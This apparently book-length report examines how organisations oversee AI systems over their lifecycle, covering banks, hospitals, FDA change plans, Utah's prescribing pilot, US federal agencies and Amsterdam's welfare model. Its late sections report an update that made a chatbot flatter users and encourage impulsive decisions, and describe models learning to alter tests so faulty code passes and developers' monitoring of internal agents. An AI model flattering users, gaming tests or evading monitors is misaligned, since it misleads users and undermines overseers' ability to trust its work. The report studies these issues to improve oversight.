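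Some of the executives took "oversight" to mean making the decisions, while others took it to mean monitoring them or dealing with exceptions. Salgado-Criado therefore borrowed a distinction from control theory. Control is whatever directly steers a system, and oversight is a layer above it that checks whether the control works and can change or withdraw it. In a hotel chain, the pricing model and the analyst who approves its prices are both part of control. The commercial director, who watches the results and can give the model different goals, oversees both.

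Oversight can be layered, as when the board oversees the commercial director. But the board is usually too far from the AI to notice a fault early, and the analysts are too close to it. Salgado-Criado concludes that the main responsibility belongs with operations managers, such as the head of the claims department at the benefits office. Like Baum and Laux, he does not count a person who approves every output as an overseer. The interviews can't independently confirm this scheme because he also used it to give the interviewees a shared vocabulary.

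The interviews are more informative about how managers design oversight. Salgado-Criado groups their answers under five headings: the significance of the decisions, the goals of oversight, the complexity of the system, the overseers' skills, and the organisation's culture and accountability.

A decision can be significant by itself, such as closing a shop, or only in combination with many others, such as setting one of the prices that together determine a chain's income. Managers tended to have one person examine individual decisions and a group watch the overall pattern. They wanted more human involvement where a decision was hard to reverse.

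How people monitor an AI system depends on its complexity, including how fast it changes and how many decisions it makes. If a system changes slowly, a manager can read a dashboard and adjust the settings by hand, but a fast-changing system needs automatic alarms to limit the damage until someone can redesign the model. A hotel chain has too many combinations of room type, hotel and future date for staff to check every price, so they review only the prices that the system flags as exceptional.

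The goals were often commercial. One hotel's algorithm for choosing photographs for travel websites kept picking young girls in swimming pools because those pictures sold rooms. Staff changed the algorithm to protect the brand's image, according to the marketing manager. The correction was right, but a company that monitors only sales and reputation will miss such a problem until it threatens one of them. At a retail chain, the algorithm maximised profit margins even when shops needed to clear old stock, so someone had to be able to change its priorities.

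The executives wanted overseers who knew both the business and the model, and who could stay independent under pressure. They said overseers examine many individual cases when a system is new, then move to summary figures once it seems reliable, which is when they may start to trust it too much.

In every case the executives described, a person held the oversight role, even where AI made all the decisions. The main reason was that the company wanted somebody to be accountable for the result. A company can want this without believing that people are better at finding errors, and it may be satisfied once someone is formally named as responsible.

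The interviews also showed that when a model's reasons were unclear, a common way to avoid explaining them was to ask the loan applicant for more documents instead of communicating a decision. Salgado-Criado calls this a double harm, because the customer gets neither an explanation nor a clear view of where the application stands. Nobody has to defend the decision if the applicant gives up, as the cleaner did over her payslips.

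### Concerns about suppliers and haste

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. All worked for organisations that had built AI into their core business. Their jobs ranged from cybersecurity to customer support, but none was a machine learning engineer.

| Concern | Participants who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
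| People need to understand a model's decisions | 13 |
| Companies rush to adopt AI without considering the risks | 13 |
| Too much automation | 10 |
| Having to take other companies' compliance on trust | 10 |
| Too few people in the loop | 8 |
| A need for ongoing monitoring | 6 |
| A person in the loop could introduce bias | 2 |

The nine of the 15 in the table who did not mention monitoring may still have seen a need for it. The concern about trusting other companies is perhaps the most useful for lifecycle oversight, because a deployer that accepts a supplier's assurances has no baseline of its own and will struggle to notice when the system gets worse.

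Some participants said their companies set up AI councils only after adopting the technology. One wanted fixed points at which a person must take over, as pilots have. Another thought a reviewer who owned shares in the company could not choose impartially between profit and ethics, a conflict of interest that few descriptions of the human in the loop mention.

### From in the loop to on the loop

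For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries from banking to defence. They asked how the practitioners decide whether to trust generative AI in software engineering. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grew.

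The reasons for keeping people in the loop varied. One bank's policy required it for every AI system. In defence surveillance, national law makes a person responsible for lethal decisions, so better technology alone would not remove people from the loop. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and gradually released from it later.

The same consultant described a case in which engineers extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The mistake had only minor consequences because the stop worked and the trial took place in a controlled environment. Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to check the system, although they offer this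 as a hypothesis for others to test.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent had already partly made the expected move, as they often let the agent run without manual approval. The two groups are not directly comparable, but a manager who describes company policy may not know how often staff switch off approvals.

The three studies rest on 45 interviews in total. They can show that a practice exists, why people adopted it and what worries them, but not how common it is. None of the samples was random, and McCormack and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks. All ten of Salgado-Criado's executives assigned oversight to a person, but even if he had drawn them at random, that result would be compatible with up to 26% of companies doing otherwise. The interviewers also did not check whether the oversight people described had caught any faults.

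### Model risk management in banks

Banks used statistical models to score borrowers long before generative AI, and US authorities have had guidance on examining credit-scoring models since 1997. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises other banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

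The three agencies replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a process that follows a model from development to daily use, with three kinds of check.

The first is *conceptual soundness*. Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, or compare the model with others if its inner workings are too complicated to judge. They normally do this before anyone uses the model. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people concerned what the model's limitations are and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely.

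In *ongoing monitoring*, the bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust the model's results, recalibrate it or build a new one.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a credit model predicts 110 defaults among 1,000 borrowers it rates as risky, and 90 among 9,000 it rates as safe. A year later, 20 of the risky borrowers and 180 of the safe ones have defaulted. The total is 200, as predicted, so an analyst who compared only the totals would have approved the model. But both groups defaulted at a rate of 2%, so the model's ratings did not separate risky borrowers from safe ones.

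All of this depends on *effective challenge*, the agencies' term for criticism by people with enough expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The analyst at the benefits office who could watch the error rates but not change the tool would not have met the last condition. The agencies also say that banks commonly keep an inventory of their models. An inventory helps a bank notice when several models depend on the same data or assumption and could fail together.

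Like the benefits office, a bank may buy a model from a vendor that refuses to disclose its code or data. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the model, monitor it and compare its predictions with results. A bank can do much of this without seeing inside the model, because it knows which borrowers repaid.

This is probably the most complete routine for overseeing models in any of these settings, but the agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refused applicants are therefore mainly a matter for other laws, such as those against discrimination. A bank could manage model risk well by this definition without checking what happened to the people it turned away.

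### How the 2026 changes affect AI

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

Banks had asked for some of these changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) told the White House's science office in October 2025 that the 2011 guidance was still an effective foundation but that clarifying it would remove barriers to AI. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarised the changes as giving banks greater flexibility. Flexibility makes sense because a small bank with two simple models should not have to copy the routine of a very large one. But independent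 checks cost money and slow new products, and a manager who wants to skip them can now point out that the guidance is not enforceable.

The new text covers traditional statistical models and AI, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI because OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) considers these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The detailed guidance therefore applies to a credit score that has changed little in ten years but not to an AI agent that makes payments. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Until they decide otherwise, each bank has to determine the right controls through its own risk management.

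Bank examiners started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group of state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

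The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" here means what the OCC called artificial intelligence until a recent executive order led it to change the term.

The framework has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring and human control. OCC (2026) suggests that a bank could classify a system by the consequences of a failure and how much it may do without a person, not by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This seems a better basis for oversight than the line drawn in April, which depends on the type of technology.

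Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, states that a person on the loop needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The OCC also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but knowing what examiners will ask gives them a reason to prepare.

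### Local checks in hospitals

A model may work less well on a hospital's own patients than it did in the developer's test, as the University of Michigan found with Epic's sepsis model. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to study how many hospitals check for this.

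In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias in the same way. That means about 40 in every 100 hospitals had checked accuracy locally, and about 29 had checked for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to evaluate predictive models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

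Some of the difference is due to money, because a local evaluation needs staff who can extract the data and judge the results. Small hospitals also have too few cases for a quick evaluation. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs roughly 100 cases to estimate that share to within about eight percentage points. The University of Michigan had 2,552 cases in about ten months. A hospital with 20 a year would need five years, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then. Small hospitals could pool their results, like the small benefits offices discussed earlier.

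Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and they may have meant different things by "evaluated". One hospital may have compared thousands of alerts with patients' records, while another looked at a few dozen before switching the model on. Hospitals that did a local evaluation may not have repeated it, so later drift may have gone unnoticed.

### Changes approved in advance

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A manufacturer that significantly changes such a device normally has to apply to the agency again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its developer wants to retrain every few months.

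The FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the manufacturer uses the plan to list the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method and the device keeps its intended use.

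Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest scans, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it with images from newer scanners. The plan would specify where the images come from, which cases the engineers must set aside for testing, and how many tumours the new version has to find. If it finds too few, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. To make the program detect broken ribs as well, the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA.

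Because somebody sets the pass mark before knowing the result, it is harder for a manufacturer to persuade itself that a disappointing test is good enough. A binding response plan at the benefits office has the same advantage.

But the FDA approves the method and does not examine every version it produces, so small losses could add up. If a plan allowed each version's tumour detection rate to be up to two percentage points lower than the previous version's, the rate could fall by ten points over five updates even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this. The test images can also become outdated, so a new version may pass and still do worse on hospitals' current patients. Even with a change plan, hospitals therefore need to monitor the device after each update.

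### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription, so a human is in the loop. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, so a wrong prescription can reach the patient, though the physician may be able to correct it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

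If 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true rate of serious errors at about 3%. With 500, the bound falls to 0.6%, which would mean 60 serious errors if 10,000 people later used the system. The true rate could be far lower, but 500 error-free prescriptions are too few to establish that.

If the AI made a serious error in one prescription out of 500 on average, it would have an 82% chance of making no serious errors in the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of making none in all 500.

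Even the 0.6% upper bound holds only if the physicians recognise every serious error. If they recognise 70%, as the caseworkers at the benefits office did, the upper bound rises to almost 0.9%. Both figures also depend on the company not changing the AI and on later patients resembling the first 500. People who volunteer early for an AI prescription may be younger or healthier than those who get one once it is routine.

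The weekly samples will add evidence slowly. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and one in 500 contains a serious error, they will find the first one after about 25 weeks on average. If the AI treats 500 patients a week, about 25 of them will have received a wrong prescription by then. A larger sample would help, as would one that favours unusual cases, such as patients who take several other medicines.

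These reviews may not show what happened to the patient. A prescription can look correct on the screen but cause a severe rash, or be for acne when the patient has another disease. Someone has to contact patients some weeks later to find such cases.

The stages do have some value. A fault that affects one patient in 20 would almost certainly appear among the first 100, when a physician could still stop the prescription. The short list of skin treatments also limits the harm a rarer error can do, which may protect patients more than the reviews do. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for blood thinners. It would also work badly at the benefits office, because a tool that handles 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day would get through 500 in less than half an hour.

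### Differences between the settings

| Setting | What people do | What can remain unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the interviews | Watch business results, handle exceptions, answer for the system | How many faults this catches |
| Banks | Validate models, monitor them, compare predictions with results | What happens to people whom a model wrongly refuses |
| Hospitals | In many cases, check accuracy on local data, less often bias | Whether anyone repeats the check |
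| Makers of AI devices with a change plan | Test each update against criteria set in advance | How the update performs on current patients |
| Utah's pilot | Approve, then review, then sample prescriptions | Rare errors and harm that appears later |

Oversight differs between these settings partly because some organisations can check predictions against outcomes more easily than others. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and its own money is at stake, so it has the data and a motive to compare predictions with results. A hospital has to work out from records whether a patient had sepsis and when it began, and experts may disagree. A hotel chain can count bookings but cannot know what it would have earned at another price.

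They also differ in who can insist on oversight. A device maker that departs from its authorised plan may need to submit a new application, and the reviews in Utah are part of the pilot the state approved. Bank supervisors cannot enforce their guidance, but they can influence banks through examinations. In the hospital survey, by contrast, many hospitals used a model without checking it locally, and those with the least money were the least likely to check.

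Almost nobody reports what share of errors human reviewers catch. Utah's pilot would be a good place to measure this. While physicians still approve every prescription, the organisers could plant mistakes, as suggested earlier for the benefits office. If the physicians rejected all of 20 clearly wrong prescriptions for fictitious patients, the share of such errors they miss would probably be below 14%. If they approved several, the state would have reason to distrust the clean results from the first 100 patients, and it would learn this before relying on a weekly sample.

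## How public agencies and AI developers practise lifecycle oversight

Utah agreed on stages of oversight for a single AI system, while the US federal government has tried to set one procedure for hundreds. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies a year to test, assess and monitor their riskiest uses of AI, or stop them. OMB also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and it ordered them to remove bureaucratic barriers in the same memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

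### The US federal minimum practices

The practices apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it plays that role in certain uses, including detecting benefit fraud and deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit. If the benefits office were a US federal agency, it would probably have to follow all seven practices.

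| Minimum practice | What it would involve at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Try the tool under realistic conditions and plan for the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, expected benefits, data quality and effects on claimants' rights |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for worse performance and harm to claimants |
| Training | Teach caseworkers to interpret flags, and assess them periodically |
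| Human oversight | Give people a suitable role and, where practicable, add a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer claimants a timely review by a person |
| Feedback | Let caseworkers and claimants comment, and use the comments |

An agency must test a system even if the supplier keeps its code secret. It can query the system and study the outputs, or give the supplier test cases to run. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. Monitoring must be designed to detect changes, including drift, in the system, its data and the setting where people use it.

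These rules are stricter than the OECD's principles, because agencies had to document the practices by 3 April 2026 and safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply. But OMB lets each agency decide how often to monitor and what error rate is too high. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so the cleaner could not rely on it to challenge an agency that had never assessed its tool.

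Agencies can lawfully skip the practices in some cases. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. If an agency concludes that a use is not high-impact after all, none of the seven practices applies.

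### Compliance after the deadline

Most federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by Brookings, a Washington research institute, found 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories. For over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about risks. They compiled these inventories before the April deadline, so the figure indicates how much work remained, not how many agencies broke the rule.

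Agencies describe their own AI uses, and even the totals are hard to compare. Brookings counted 41 agencies and a 69% increase in uses over 2024, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 56 agencies and a 105% increase.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline. The rule had had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and taken four others out of deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards.

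NASA's answer was less convincing. It told the reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to its own inventory it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security had one of the most sensitive uses, an app called Mobile Fortify that immigration officers use to identify people from photographs. FedScoop had reported before the deadline that officers were using the app before the agency had finished its impact assessment.

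Homeland Security later updated its inventory, but in October *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department still fell short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### Waivers and changed labels

Waivers were rare. FedScoop described one in use at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

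Agencies may have little need for waivers because removing the high-impact label from a use is easier. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy removed the label from two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Customs and Border Protection did the same for an identity service for travellers without giving a justification, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies across the government had presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not.

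Among the uses Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 that agencies had labelled as risky in 2024 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight others gained the label. Agencies do not appear to be avoiding the rules on a large scale, and some of the changes were probably right. But in more than half of the 32 cases, the agency removed the label because it said the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision.

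That reason is hard for an outsider to check. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, pointed out that high-impact systems usually inform a person's decision, so it is hard to tell whether the AI's output or the person's judgement is the principal basis for it. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

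The benefits office could exploit this. If a caseworker has to approve every flag, the director could argue that the caseworker's judgement is the basis for stopping a payment and that the tool is only an aid. The office would then have no duty to test or monitor the tool, even if the caseworker approved nearly everything it flagged. OMB tried to prevent this by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it lets the agency decide which uses qualify.

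Friedler's test would cover many more systems, and an office that has to assess even spelling checkers will probably do all its assessments badly. It might be better to choose which systems to assess by how their errors affect people. A system that flags people for fraud would then always be covered, no matter who approves the flag.

Some officials have read the definition narrowly. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, though again only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

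The Small Business Administration was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers maintained that this was not a high-impact use, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general, an independent internal auditor, disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory, and the agency had not yet convened its AI governance board. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

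Waivers may become more common. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the department adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on certain uses. The directive cannot override the department's duties to OMB, but a single official who can waive every internal rule is a weak safeguard.

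### What the auditors found

Auditors can check whether agencies did what they reported. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, auditors examined five AI uses and found no testing documents for four of them. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that managers told the auditors staff had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting the checks. The checks may have been good, but without a record of them, later monitoring has no baseline. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Congress's audit office, GAO, also found that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools meant to help build criminal cases.

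Auditors from the USDA Office of Inspector General picked eight of the Department of Agriculture's AI uses that looked high-impact and asked for the documents behind their classification (*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The department had not performed or documented the reviews as required. The auditors chose the eight uses by judgement, so the result does not give a failure rate for the department. They also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational uses had started without the security authorisation its own rules require. The department relied on an annual survey in which staff reported their own AI uses, rather than a continuously updated inventory. The auditors concluded that the department had put adopting AI ahead of controlling it. The department agreed to fix the problems, with some of the work due by the end of 2026.

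Staff shortages could make that harder. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the same department considered keeping a human in the loop untenable because of cuts. An agency in that position could still provide oversight, since OMB asks for oversight suited to the use and does not ask for a person to approve every output. The agency could check samples of outputs or run fewer systems, but both need some staff.

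### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The VA had one of the better compliance records in April, but its auditors found a large gap outside the high-impact category. Staff could use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that of 135 prompts staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The department classified another note-drafting tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and gave it the matching safeguards, but it did not do this for the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. The auditors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

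They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained made-up information. The researchers judged 44% of these errors to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. About one sentence in 150 therefore contained a major error. If these errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. The study did not test the department's tools, so its figures are only a rough guide to how common such errors might be.

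The auditors also searched the department's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This doesn't show that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record showed whether a chat tool had helped to write it. A doctor who found an error might not have known where it came from. The department now plans to add a category and write rules for clinical use by April 2027.

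### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam went further than most of these agencies in testing a model, then abandoned it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Until then, caseworkers had decided which welfare applications to investigate, and the city wanted a model called Smart Check to help. It hoped to investigate fewer innocent people, find more errors and treat applicants more equally. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, since its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

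The model used 15 characteristics, such as whether someone had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what had raised a score. A high score led to an investigation by a person, not to an automatic refusal.

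The city consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because its members objected to treating people who ask for help as potential fraudsters and doubted that the benefits justified the risk. The city went ahead despite these objections, so the consultation let the people affected give their views but not block the project.

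In the first bias tests, the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants from migrant backgrounds. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can be related to it. The developers then reweighted the training data. For example, the records might contain 200 faulty applications from migrants and 100 from other people only because investigators checked migrants twice as often. Counting each faulty application from a migrant as half a case would keep the model from associating migrants with more mistakes. After reweighting, the bias in the tests largely disappeared.

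A city also has to decide what equal treatment means. For example, a model might screen two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in group A and 200 in group B. If it finds half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, sound applicants in both groups face the same risk of a wrong flag. But 45 of the 95 flags in group A are wrong (47%), compared with 40 of 140 in group B (29%). The model is fair by the first measure but not the second, and the city usually cannot equalise both.

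In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November, after spending about €500,000 on it.

The city reasoned that the pilot had not delivered the improvement that would have justified the model. It could have adjusted the weights again, but an earlier correction had produced a new bias, so it had little reason to expect another to work. Some critics thought the city should have reached this conclusion much earlier. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate the city had consulted, saw the project as a technical answer to a political question about how a city should treat people who need support.

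One argument against stopping is that caseworkers, who went back to choosing whom to investigate, have biases too. A city that drops a biased model without examining its staff may only have made the bias harder to measure. That would be a good reason to apply the same tests to the caseworkers, but not to keep a model that performed no better than they did.

The city could stop the pilot because it had something to compare the model with, a politician willing to end it, and caseworkers who could still do the job. But the pilot did harm real applicants, who were investigated because of wrong flags.

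### OpenAI's withdrawn update

AI developers can update a product for hundreds of millions of people in a day, so they have less time to find a fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes what went wrong.

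Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests for serious harms. It also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results looked good, and these users seemed to like the update. But some expert testers who tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

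The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked useful. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that using these ratings weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The comparison between users had a similar weakness, because a model can do well in it by flattering them.

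By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring use and reading feedback, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then changed its release process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the figures look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let users opt in to a trial phase to give early feedback, and announce smaller updates.

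Monitoring and rollback worked quickly here, partly because the fault was easy to recognise in conversation and the old version was ready. A fault that affected only a few vulnerable users could have lasted much longer. In its account, OpenAI does not say what happened to people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

Under the new rule on testers' doubts, OpenAI must choose how strong a doubt has to be to delay an update, a choice of threshold like the one caseworkers face. If it delayed every update that felt slightly off to a tester, it would hold back many good ones. A sensible response to a vague doubt would be to look for a test that could confirm it. In this case, that would have meant measuring how often the model agreed with users who were wrong.

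### Twenty companies' descriptions of themselves

Most developers have not published such a detailed account of a failure. Broader information comes from the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Organisations answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed submissions from 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and some much smaller ones.

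AI developers generally described risk management as continuing after release. Their methods included testing at several points in the lifecycle, monitoring for misuse, channels for users and outside researchers to report problems, and procedures for responding to incidents. The OECD found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole.

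The submissions are self-descriptions by organisations that chose to take part. They help show which practices companies consider normal, and published promises make it easier to criticise companies that break them. But as in the hospital survey, the same answer can describe very different practices, so the submissions cannot show how well anyone's monitoring works. They also don't cover what companies outside the framework do.

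### Monitoring before release and inside the company

Developers have begun to monitor their models before customers use them. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A model can learn to cheat at this stage, for instance by changing a test so that faulty software passes it, and may keep cheating once people use it.

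The incidents described earlier, in which models broke into real systems during tests, are a good reason for such monitoring. Developers also use their own models as research and programming agents, which may have access to valuable code and computers. The company is then both provider and deployer, so no customer can complain about a fault or threaten to buy from someone else. If the company's own monitoring misses a problem, outsiders may not learn of it until it has spread beyond the company.

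OpenAI's figure measures how much its monitoring covers, not the share of problems it catches. A system can record all activity without anyone reviewing the records. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders look, and their findings are stronger evidence than the company's own description could be.

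### Written procedures and evidence of effect

To show that an impact assessment had an effect, an agency would have to point to something it did differently as a result, such as cancelling a use or changing a threshold, and not just to the completed form. The VA took four uses out of deployment, which may be an example, but the inventory does not establish whether the department found a fault or only wanted to avoid the paperwork. Amsterdam's decision is better evidence because the city had compared the model with its caseworkers and published results that counted against its project.

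OpenAI's reforms are harder to judge. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one in five updates released under the old process was bad, there would be a 33% chance that the next five were all fine even if the reforms had achieved nothing. It would take 14 good updates in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Planted faults would give a quicker answer here too. OpenAI could put deliberately sycophantic models through the new release process and count how many the reviewers block.

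Federal agencies could learn something similar from their inventories if they added a few results to the compliance fields. For each high-impact use, an agency could report how many errors its monitoring found, the longest time any error went unnoticed, and what the agency changed as a result.
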